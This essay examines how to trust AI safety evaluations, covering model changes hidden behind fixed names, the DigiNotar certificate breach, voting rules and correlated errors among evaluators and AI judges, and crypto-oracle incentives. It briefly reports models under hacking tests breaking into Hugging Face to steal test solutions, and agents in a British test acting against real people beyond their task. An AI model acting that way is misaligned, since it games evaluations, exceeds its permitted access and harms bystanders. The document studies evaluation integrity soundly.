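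LMArena had already changed its rules in April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, because of a different problem with Llama 4. The version that ranked high on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the versions differed, and it updated its policies to make evaluations fairer and easier to reproduce. The new policies did not end private testing, which LMArena went on to defend.

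### When the name stays and the model changes

People who downloaded Llama 4 could at least keep a fixed copy. Most customers of the leading developers instead send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can change the model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or the hardware it runs on without changing its name.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use "referential security" to mean the ability to establish which system a safety claim was about. They call a claim "bound" if the system's name leads everyone who relies on it to the same configuration that the evaluator tested, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but a hospital relying on the claim cannot tell whether that system is the one answering its questions.

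Test results can become unreliable without any dishonesty. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Because the model's name never changed, a researcher who had tested it the previous week could not tell whether the results still applied, and users could not tell which version they had.

OpenAI did return a "system fingerprint" with each answer that might have helped, a code that was supposed to identify the configuration behind the answer. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from the same account every time, so nothing on their side should have changed the code.

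Each of the six names returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to mean that the developer has fixed the version, but their fingerprints varied too. For every name, the most common fingerprint appeared in less than a fifth of the answers.

OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the fingerprint covers. A new one might reflect only different hardware or software serving the same weights, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI changed a model's weights 223 times in two months. The fingerprints did carry some information. The undated name GPT-4o shared 121 of them with the dated version from August 2024, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version.

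The fingerprints were nearly useless to a relying party, though. A hospital that asked for a new evaluation whenever it saw an unfamiliar fingerprint would be asking constantly, but if it ignored them it could miss a real change. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface does not return a fingerprint. Connecticut requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, but they too may not know about a change unless the developer reports it.

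A dishonest developer could go further and tune a changed model to give the old answers to questions an evaluator is likely to ask. An outsider can regularly send the same questions and watch for changes in the answers, which should eventually expose careless or routine changes to the model. This works much less well against a developer who recognises the questions, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising them as ordinary traffic from varied accounts and locations. Their stronger proposal is for secure hardware to sign each answer together with the configuration that produced it, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

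### The break-in at DigiNotar

Web browsers have a problem similar to the hospital's. A browser can't check for itself whether a site presented as google.com belongs to Google, so it relies on a certificate authority, a company that checks this and signs a certificate. In 2011, browsers generally accepted a certificate for any site from any authority on their list. An intruder who wanted to impersonate Google could therefore target the most poorly defended authority rather than Google itself.

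DigiNotar was on the list, and outside auditors had certified its procedures. But the security firm Fox-IT later found that its certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them. An intruder got into the network in June 2011, and in July used DigiNotar's systems to sign at least 531 forged certificates. One of them was valid for every google.com address. Fox-IT traced its use to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, where someone was apparently using it to intercept Google traffic, including email.

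DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19. It cancelled the forgeries it could find but missed the Google one, and it did not warn the public. The forgery was discovered in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome had a separate built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. The signature was valid, so a browser without such a list would have accepted the forgery.

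Within days, the main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers. Browsers then rejected its legitimate certificates too, including those on many Dutch government websites, and the government took control of the company's operations. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The industry later adopted transparency logs, which are public lists of certificates. Google, for example, can search them for certificates for its sites that it did not request.

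If someone stole an AI evaluator's signing key, anyone relying on its certificates would face much the same choice as the browser makers. They could keep accepting the certificates, including any forged ones, or reject them all and lose the evidence for every system the evaluator had honestly tested. A hospital would probably be slower to reject the certificates than the browser makers were, because it could not easily switch off a model its doctors used every day.

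No comparable attack on a register of AI safety results seems to be publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, since few such registers exist and DigiNotar kept its break-in quiet for more than a month. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the closest case in July 2026. Models being tested on their hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and taken the test's solutions from its production database.

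Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company also found no sign that the intruder had written to its database from the machines it examined, though the article notes that such findings are limited to what the investigators looked at. An intruder who could write to such a database, rather than only steal answers, might change an answer key or a published score. An honest evaluator who used the altered key would then sign the wrong result.

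## How much safer are several evaluators than one?

If five evaluators each wrongly pass an unsafe system 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly passes it less than 1% of the time. If half of each evaluator's mistakes are shared by all five, that rate rises to about 5%, and adding more evaluators barely lowers it. Experiments with AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) suggest that shared mistakes are common.

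### Independent mistakes and shared ones

Take three evaluators first. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

or 2.8%. With five evaluators, at least three have to be wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four are wrong.

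Now suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all five at once, such as a leaked test or a faulty scoring program that they all use. This is a common-cause error. Each evaluator still errs 10% of the time overall, so its chance of error in the remaining cases, q, must satisfy

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10

which gives q ≈ 0.053. The majority is always wrong in the shared 5% of cases. In the other 95%, it is wrong only if at least three evaluators err separately, and the same formula with q in place of 0.1 puts that chance at about 0.0013. The total is

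0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1%. Three evaluators would give 5.8%, and a thousand would give 5.0%. No number of evaluators can push the error below 5%, because in the shared cases nobody votes correctly. A relying party can't see this from the evaluators' individual records, since each one errs 10% of the time whether or not the mistakes are shared.

### Majority or veto

A majority is not the only possible rule. Suppose that each evaluator also wrongly fails a safe system 10% of the time, and that these mistakes are either independent or half shared in the same way. With five evaluators, the results are:

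| To get a certificate, a system must pass | False passes, independent | False passes, half shared | False failures, independent | False failures, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three evaluators | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| At least four | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% | 27.5% |

The last rule passes a system only if all five evaluators vote to pass it, so any one of them can block a certificate. A stricter rule would also require all five to agree before refusing a certificate, and would send split votes for more testing. If the evaluators' mistakes were independent, they would split 41% of the time.

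If mistakes are independent, a blocking rule almost eliminates false passes but refuses 41% of safe systems, which might be worth it for a system that could kill many people. If half the mistakes are shared, switching from a majority rule to a blocking rule is a very bad trade, because it lowers false passes only from 5.1% to 5.0% and raises false failures from 5.1% to 27.5%.

If a developer bribes one of five otherwise independent evaluators, an unsafe system needs only two mistakes from the other four to pass under majority rule, and its chance of passing rises from 0.9% to 5.2%. If the developer bribes three, the system always passes. Under the blocking rule, one bribe is nearly useless because the other four evaluators must all err as well. But a rival who wants to stop a safe system, or an official with a grudge against its developer, needs to corrupt only one evaluator. Requiring four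 passes out of five is a decent compromise, since one corrupt evaluator can't block a system and one bribe gives an unsafe system only a 0.4% chance of passing. The worst rule is to accept a pass from any one of the five, which is in effect what happens when a developer may publish the most favourable of several reports.

### Why agreement doesn't make a claim true

The computer scientists Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to reach agreement when f of them may lie arbitrarily, including by telling different participants different things. It needs four participants to withstand one liar and seven to withstand two. Many blockchains depend on a version of this result. Their participants are validators, who each check or vote on an entry before the network accepts it.

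Suppose up to f of a group's n participants may lie. A liar may also stay silent, and the others can't distinguish a silent liar from an honest participant with a slow connection. The group must therefore be able to decide after hearing from only n − f participants. But the f who are missing may all be honest, in which case f of the answers received could be lies and only n − 2f honest. The honest answers are sure to outnumber the lies only if n − 2f > f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. With three participants and one liar, the group might have to decide from one true answer and one false one.

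The original proof assumed participants couldn't sign their messages. If they can, and if messages always arrive on time, an honest majority is enough. So five AI evaluators who each publish a signed verdict by a fixed deadline could outvote two liars, provided the three honest ones were right. If messages may arrive arbitrarily late, the group needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

The theorem does not cover that proviso. It guarantees that the honest participants reach the same decision and that, if they all began with the same value, they settle on that value, but the value can still be false. If seven validators all took their figure from the faulty τ-bench scoring program, they would agree on the same inflated success rate, even though none of them had lied and the protocol had worked correctly.

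### Several keys for one certificate

A threshold signature uses cryptography to enforce a voting rule. The evaluators split one signing key into n shares, and they can sign a certificate with any k of those shares but not with fewer.

When any two of three evaluators must be able to sign, the key can be split using a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each evaluator gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one evaluator alone learns nothing about the key. Larger values of k need a more complicated curve. In practice, each evaluator computes part of the signature from its own share and a program combines the parts, so nobody has to assemble the whole key. A hospital then checks the certificate against one public key, as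 if a single evaluator had signed it.

Requiring three of five key shares is a good defence against theft. If an intruder has a 2% chance each year of stealing any given share, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three in a year is about one in 13,000. But thefts may not be independent. At DigiNotar, a single administrator's password gave access to every certificate server. Similarly, five shares on one cloud provider's machines might be no safer than one, because a single break-in could expose them all.

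Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing a voting rule. If three of the five shares are required, forging a certificate takes three stolen or corrupt shares, and blocking one takes three refusals. If all five are required, forgery takes five stolen or corrupt shares, but a single refusal or lost share blocks every certificate.

A valid threshold signature shows that at least k shares went into it, but not that k evaluators ran the test. Some may have signed because they trusted another evaluator's result. Some schemes also hide which evaluators signed, which makes it harder to hold them responsible for a false pass. With only five evaluators, it may be better to publish a separate, ordinary signature from each.

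### What AI evaluators have in common

Separate evaluators can still share the same questions, software, graders and funding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, Britain and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends that most evaluators start by surveying public benchmarks, and mentions two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, that come with many of these benchmarks installed. It also suggests considering whether others have already reported results on the same benchmark.

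This advice is sensible because evaluators will often be short of resources, as the Network notes, and because it makes their results easier to compare. But five evaluators who followed it could all run the same leaked test with the same software. The Network also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements, and says that keeping questions private reduces the risk of leaks. Both practices would reduce the shared error, particularly if each evaluator wrote its own questions and hired its own graders.

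Funding and access are also possible common causes of error. A few donors support much of the field. If the developer withholds a document from all five evaluators, or gives them all the wrong version of the model, a vote among them can't correct the resulting error.

Governments that test models can also prevent a second test by another country. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request by October 11.

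### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

The best measurements of shared error come from studies of AI judges, because researchers can give dozens of them the same questions and compare their answers. Evaluators increasingly use AI judges to grade safety tests, so they can inherit the judges' mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another, the judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

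In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

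Kohli summarises this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured r = 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above about 2.6. The invented evaluators who share half their mistakes have a correlation of 0.47, so the example is a little more pessimistic than Kohli's data.

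Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge who disagrees with most people about them isn't necessarily wrong. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer ones would probably make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

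A panel can still be better than a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts, used to check labels on products for sale online. The panel outperformed every one of its members, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Identifying the best model requires knowing the right answers. An evaluator who doesn't know them can at least use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

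### Different companies, similar errors

An obvious remedy is to choose judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models from five families. They calculated the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' separate error rates on false claims. The first term is the overlap that would happen by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

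With one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing judges from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain why. For two judges who each err 10% of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both err on the same case from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each judge's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.0%. So an evaluator may do better to look for a more accurate second judge than for a less correlated one.

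Correlations between pairs of evaluators also don't show how many unsafe systems every evaluator misses. Suppose three evaluators test 1,000 unsafe systems, each misses 100, and any two of them have 30 misses in common. All three could miss the same 30 systems, in which case a majority vote and a blocking rule each pass those 30. Alternatively, each pair could share a different 30, with no system that all three miss. A majority vote then passes 90 unsafe systems, and a blocking rule passes none. The best voting rule can therefore differ even when the error rates and correlations are identical.

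Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, in general, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. He measured that rate for 67 models. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those 17 problems.

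There is less evidence about safety tests than about mathematics and sentence pairs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. If every judge has this weakness, a panel will pass the same bad financial advice that each judge would pass alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that averaging doesn't remove an error common to all judges, and that nobody can detect the error from the judges' scores without outside information or further assumptions.

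People probably share fewer mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. But an evaluation organisation consists of more than its graders, and nobody seems to have measured how often whole organisations miss the same danger.

### When governments test the same model

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same test of school mathematics. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. When the institutes compared their code and records, they found that their programs extracted the final answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

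The second and third results were useful because they differed from the first, which gave the institutes a reason to look for an error instead of taking a vote. If all three had started with Singapore's code, they might have agreed on 89.9% and not checked further.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise, in which nine governments and institutions tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. For fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants mostly checked the results in their own languages. This provided a second check on the grading but not on the test itself. For hacking, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran tests after agreeing on consistent set-ups, and one of the two benchmarks used code from an American government centre. Sharing code made sense because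 the purpose was to improve testing methods, but a fault in that code could have affected everyone's results.

The exercise did compare AI judges directly with human graders in a safety test. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the graders about whether an agent had passed in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both judges tended to be more lenient than the people, which is the kind of error that produces false passes, though they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. They classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The people also disagreed among themselves about borderline tasks, so not every discrepancy was an error by the judges.

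### The price of another opinion

Each extra evaluator is another place from which secret questions or model weights can leak. If each evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious leak, and leaks are independent, five evaluators have a 9.6% chance of at least one serious leak.

The tests themselves can also do harm. During a British hacking test, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October 1, it could resume most of its work. A small private evaluator would struggle to do the same, and each additional evaluator would need its own precautions.

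Staff may be the tightest limit on using several evaluators. Five teams the size of METR's at Anthropic would need more than twelve people to evaluate one developer, and would also take up its employees' time. Krywko also quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls placing auditors among a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Five teams in the same office might all become friendly with the same employees.

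Delay depends on the voting rule. If each of five evaluators independently has an 80% chance of finishing within a month, there is a 33% chance that all five finish by then and a 94% chance that at least three do. Under a blocking rule, a developer would usually have to wait for the slowest evaluator, so an evaluator could delay a release without voting against it.

Adding evaluators brings these costs, but the benefit shrinks quickly with each one. If half the mistakes are shared, going from one evaluator to a majority of three cuts false passes from 10% to 5.8%, and going from three to five cuts them only to 5.1%. The money for the fourth and fifth would probably do more good if spent on something the first three lack, such as new questions, human graders or a legal right to documents that the developer withheld.

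A regulator could estimate the shared error by giving all the evaluators models that it knows to be unsafe and counting how many every evaluator passes. Even if every model was caught by at least one evaluator, the regulator would need to test 59 models to be 95% confident that the shared error was below 5%. It could make these models by retraining ordinary ones to misbehave, but the evaluators might be better at catching faults that somebody knows how to plant than faults that nobody has thought of.

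## Can rewards and penalties make independent validators report truthfully?

Rewards and penalties can keep validators honest when they can check a fact easily, everyone soon learns the right answer, and they would lose more by lying than a briber would pay them. Cryptocurrency developers have built several such schemes to report prices and settle bets. AI safety tests rarely meet those conditions, and no certification of a frontier model appears to have used such a scheme.

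### Committees that fetch data

In the simplest design, a committee of servers fetches the same figure, often from different sources, and a program combines the answers. If seven servers report a price as $99, $100, $100, $101, $102, $900 and $900, the program can take the median (the middle value), which is $101. The median would be the same however high the two $900 reports were. Chainlink, the largest network of this type, mostly supplies prices.

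Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that a committee can relay its sources faithfully if only a limited share of its members, such as less than a third, are malicious. It can't make the sources correct. In April 2026, for example, a betting market on the temperature in Paris took its answer from a single airport sensor, which contradicted every other weather source in the city. A committee of honest validators reading that sensor would have reported the same false temperature. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, one trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities were investigating whether someone had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

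The members also have to be different people. Orisi, an early Bitcoin oracle, used several anonymous reporters, and Caldarelli notes that one person could have posed as many of them.

### Paying validators who match the majority

Some facts aren't available from any source that a program can read, so people have to vote on them. Many schemes pay only the validators who vote with the majority. This is a Schelling game, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people converge on the answer they expect others to give. If validators expect each other to report truthfully, they have a financial reason to do the same.

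Reporting truthfully pays only because validators expect the others to do the same. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges choose the face they think the other judges will choose. This makes little difference when the answer is obvious, as with who won a football match.

Paying validators for matching the majority can reward them for skipping the safety test when most applicants are safe. Suppose 5% of systems are unsafe, a validator's test is right 90% of the time, and the other validators' majority is right 99% of the time. A validator who runs the test and reports the result will match the majority about 89% of the time. One who skips the test and always votes "pass" will match it about 94% of the time, and so earns more even before counting the cost of the test. If every validator does this, every system will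 pass, including the unsafe ones.

### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction is an attempt to fix this by paying validators for answers that are informative about other validators' answers, so always voting "pass" earns nothing. One version pays two validators a bonus when they agree about the same system, and charges them the same amount when their answers about two different systems agree. If both always vote "pass", the charge cancels the bonus every time.

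Honest testers gain only a little on average. With the same 5% of unsafe systems and tests that are right 90% of the time, two honest validators agree about the same system 82% of the time. Their answers about two different systems agree 76% of the time, because most answers are "pass". The expected gain is the difference between these rates, or about 6% of the bonus. If a test costs $40,000, the bonus has to be about $660,000 for honest testing to break even, and an honest validator would lose $660,000 in roughly one round in seven.

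Collusion is a worse problem. Validators could agree to pass every developer whose name begins with a letter from A to M and fail the rest. If that splits the applicants evenly, their reports on the same system always match and their reports on different systems match half the time. They would then earn 50% of the bonus without testing anything, which is eight times what honest validators earn. Gensyn acknowledges that peer prediction depends on fragile assumptions, including that people report simultaneously and don't communicate.

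### Reports that stand unless someone objects

Voting on every question is slow, so "optimistic" oracles vote only on disputed ones. UMA, the oracle service that settles most of Polymarket's bets, works this way:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a deposit.
2. For a set period, usually between two hours and two days, anyone may dispute the answer by posting a deposit of their own.
3. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the deposit back.
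4. If somebody does, holders of UMA's digital token vote, with more tokens giving more votes. Each voter first submits a hash of their vote and reveals the vote later, so nobody can copy the others.
5. The losing side of the dispute forfeits its deposit, and token holders who voted with the minority lose some of their tokens.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of UMA's proposals and that a vote takes two to four days. Few proposals therefore need a vote, but the system relies on somebody noticing a false answer in time. If nobody outside can check an answer, the lack of a dispute isn't evidence that it is true.

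### What it costs to corrupt a vote

All these schemes need to meet the same condition, which is that corrupting the vote must cost more than it earns. If an attacker needs k validators, each of whom would lose a stake S by lying, and a false result is worth V to the attacker, the condition is

k × S > V

If five validators each stake $200,000, an attacker must bribe three of them to get a majority. Each will want slightly more than the stake, so the bribes come to a little over $600,000. That might protect a certificate worth $300,000, but a certificate worth $50 million would earn the attacker more than 80 times the cost of the bribes. Protecting it would require each validator to stake more than $16.7 million, or about 500 validators to stake $200,000 each.

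*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) points out that even a centralised oracle has to meet some version of this condition. The value of a false result also includes side bets on the outcome. A false safety certificate could profit an investor who has bet on the developer's share price, as well as the developer.

Even $600,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that liars always lose their stakes. If the chance of exposure is only 20%, as in the back-check examples, each validator's expected loss is $40,000, and bribing three would cost about $120,000. If the scheme takes stakes only from the minority, three bribed validators out of five lose nothing because they are the majority, and the two honest validators lose their stakes instead.

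Rewarding whistleblowers can raise the cost of bribery. If a validator who exposes the other two receives their $400,000 in stakes and keeps its own $200,000, bribing all three costs about $1.8 million. Kota says that Chainlink's design is similar in that the necessary bribe grows faster than the total deposits. But $1.8 million is still far less than $50 million, and somebody still has to rule that the whistleblower is right.

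### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker may not have to pay the bribes. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) describes an attack that it credits to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker promises to pay validators who vote the wrong way, but only if the majority votes the right way, so the attacker pays nothing if most validators vote the wrong way.

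Say a system deserves to fail, and the scheme pays $1,000 to each validator who votes with the majority. The attacker offers $1,100 to anyone who votes "pass" and ends up in the minority. A validator's earnings are then:

| | Most others vote "fail" | Most others vote "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "fail" | $1,000 | $0 |
| Vote "pass", without the offer | $0 | $1,000 |
| Vote "pass", with the offer | $1,100, from the attacker | $1,000, from the scheme |

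With the offer, voting "pass" pays better in both columns. If all five validators see this and care only about money, they all vote "pass". Nobody is then in the minority, so the attacker owes nothing and the scheme pays the validators for lying. If the attack fails, at most two of the five voted "pass", and the attacker owes at most $2,200.

Stakes raise the amount the attacker must promise. If minority voters also lose $200,000, the attacker must offer each validator about $201,100 and have about $402,000 available to pay two validators. But the attacker gets all of it back if the attack works. A larger stake also makes honest validators more nervous, since anyone who votes "fail" while the others give in loses $200,000.

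Validators have to believe that the attacker will pay. A program on a blockchain can assure them by holding the money and releasing it automatically once the votes are public. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* calls the attack theoretical, and validators who value their honesty at more than $100 might refuse if they trusted the others to refuse too. But *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) implements and evaluates three bribery contracts aimed at the validators who maintain Ethereum, and calculates an optimal bribe of about $34,000 per validator for one of them. These validators agree on a ledger rather than report outside facts, but the same kind of contract could pay an oracle's voters.

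### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments were negotiating but had signed nothing. UMA's token holders settled the market as "yes" anyway, which decided about $7 million in bets.

Many users suspected a "whale", someone with enough tokens to influence the vote. Gensyn says one holder with more than 25% of the voting tokens forced the result. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified a voter with about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest stakes. Neither stake would normally be a majority, so other voters probably voted the same way. They may have believed the answer was "yes", or expected the whale to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority.

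Polymarket gave a different account, according to CoinDesk (Malwa, 2025). It called the result unexpected and said the market had been resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds. It promised clearer rules. Nobody seems to have made a large profit from the vote, which is some evidence against a planned fraud but not evidence that the result was accurate.

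In August 2025, UMA approved a change that lets only approved addresses propose answers on Polymarket. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and the company behind UMA, and of users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Anyone could still dispute a proposal. The change should reduce hasty proposals, but it kept the token holders' vote, which had gone wrong in March. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* reports that Polymarket's newer contracts still use UMA, with added controls over who may propose an answer and settle a request.

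Power over the vote has stayed concentrated. In 2025, *SoK* found that 13 wallets held more than 65% of the votes, enough to decide any dispute. In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Gensyn adds that nine wallets with nearly half the votes were on the winning side of almost every dispute they voted on. They may have been right every time, but a group with that many votes would usually win even when it was wrong.

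Critics of the 2025 change said that clearer rules would do more good. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) offer some evidence against this. They asked AI models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events rather than unclear rules, but the models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity.

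### The case for using these schemes on AI

The best argument for decentralised validation is that it doesn't need the developer's permission. An evaluator that wants to work with Anthropic or OpenAI again has a reason to soften its criticism, whereas an anonymous challenger can collect the deposit by proving that a report is false. An employee who knew that a test had been rigged could do the same.

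Deposits also keep out evaluators who can't afford a penalty, unless they find a backer. The *Wall Street Journal* could link UMA's voters to their bets because blockchain records are public, but outsiders usually learn about an AI evaluator's conflicts of interest only if the evaluator discloses them.

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol of this kind for work whose correctness nobody can guarantee in advance, including AI evaluation. An evaluator posts a deposit, runs a set of tests, and publishes the result with evidence and hashes of the intermediate files. Anyone may challenge any step. Verifiers, who also post deposits, rule on the challenge. Others may challenge that ruling, and the process repeats until a decision survives a full challenge period. The evaluator could also use a deposit to back a lasting claim, such as a claim that a model rejects certain requests, and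 challengers would profit if the claim failed in use.

Shi and Joo work for the company that is developing the protocol, and they claim that it makes truth "the only rational outcome". Their condition is

B > F / P

where B is the deposit, F is the cost of exposing an error, and P is the estimated chance that there is one. If exposing an error costs $100,000 and challengers think 10% of reports are false, a deposit above $1 million makes checking worthwhile.

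But P depends on how well the scheme works. With a $1 million deposit, if only 1% of reports were false, a check would earn $10,000 on average and cost $100,000. Challengers would stop checking, and lying would become safe again. The rate of false reports would therefore tend to settle near 10%, where checking breaks even. A $50 million deposit would bring it down to 0.2%, but few evaluators could post one. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit. This is sensible and much like the back-checks in Gujarat, but someone then has to choose and pay the challengers.

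Their condition also omits the value of a false report to the developer. Suppose the evaluator deposits $1.1 million, the certificate is worth $50 million to the developer, and challengers catch nine out of ten false reports. The developer's expected gain from a false report is still $5 million, while compensating the evaluator for the expected loss of its deposit would cost about $1 million.

Shi and Joo present *Operator* as a design and report no trials of it. As of August 2026, Allen and colleagues found that decentralised governance had not yet gained real adoption in mainstream AI.

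### AI models as neutral reporters

Gensyn, which is developing its own oracle, proposes that an AI model give the first answer to every question. The model's weights and instructions would be set before betting opened, so that bets could not influence it. Token holders could overturn a disputed answer only by a very large majority. Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 95% of the votes for a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

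The table compares this with a rule that lets a simple majority overturn the answer. The comparison assumes that an attacker always wants the false result and that all other voters know the truth and vote for it.

| Attacker's share of the votes | False results if a simple majority can overturn | False results if 95% must agree to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | None | None |
| 5% to 50% | None | 5% |
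| 50% to 95% | All | 5% |
| More than 95% | All | All |

The high threshold is an improvement if a few large holders might control half the votes, but it also lets an attacker with only 6% of the votes block corrections to the model's mistakes.

Kota gave three models the same search results and 1,189 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. Weighting their votes by confidence gave the right answer 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model, because their errors were correlated. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, since models could switch from a right answer to another model's confident wrong one. But when all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. The models were small or old by current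 standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

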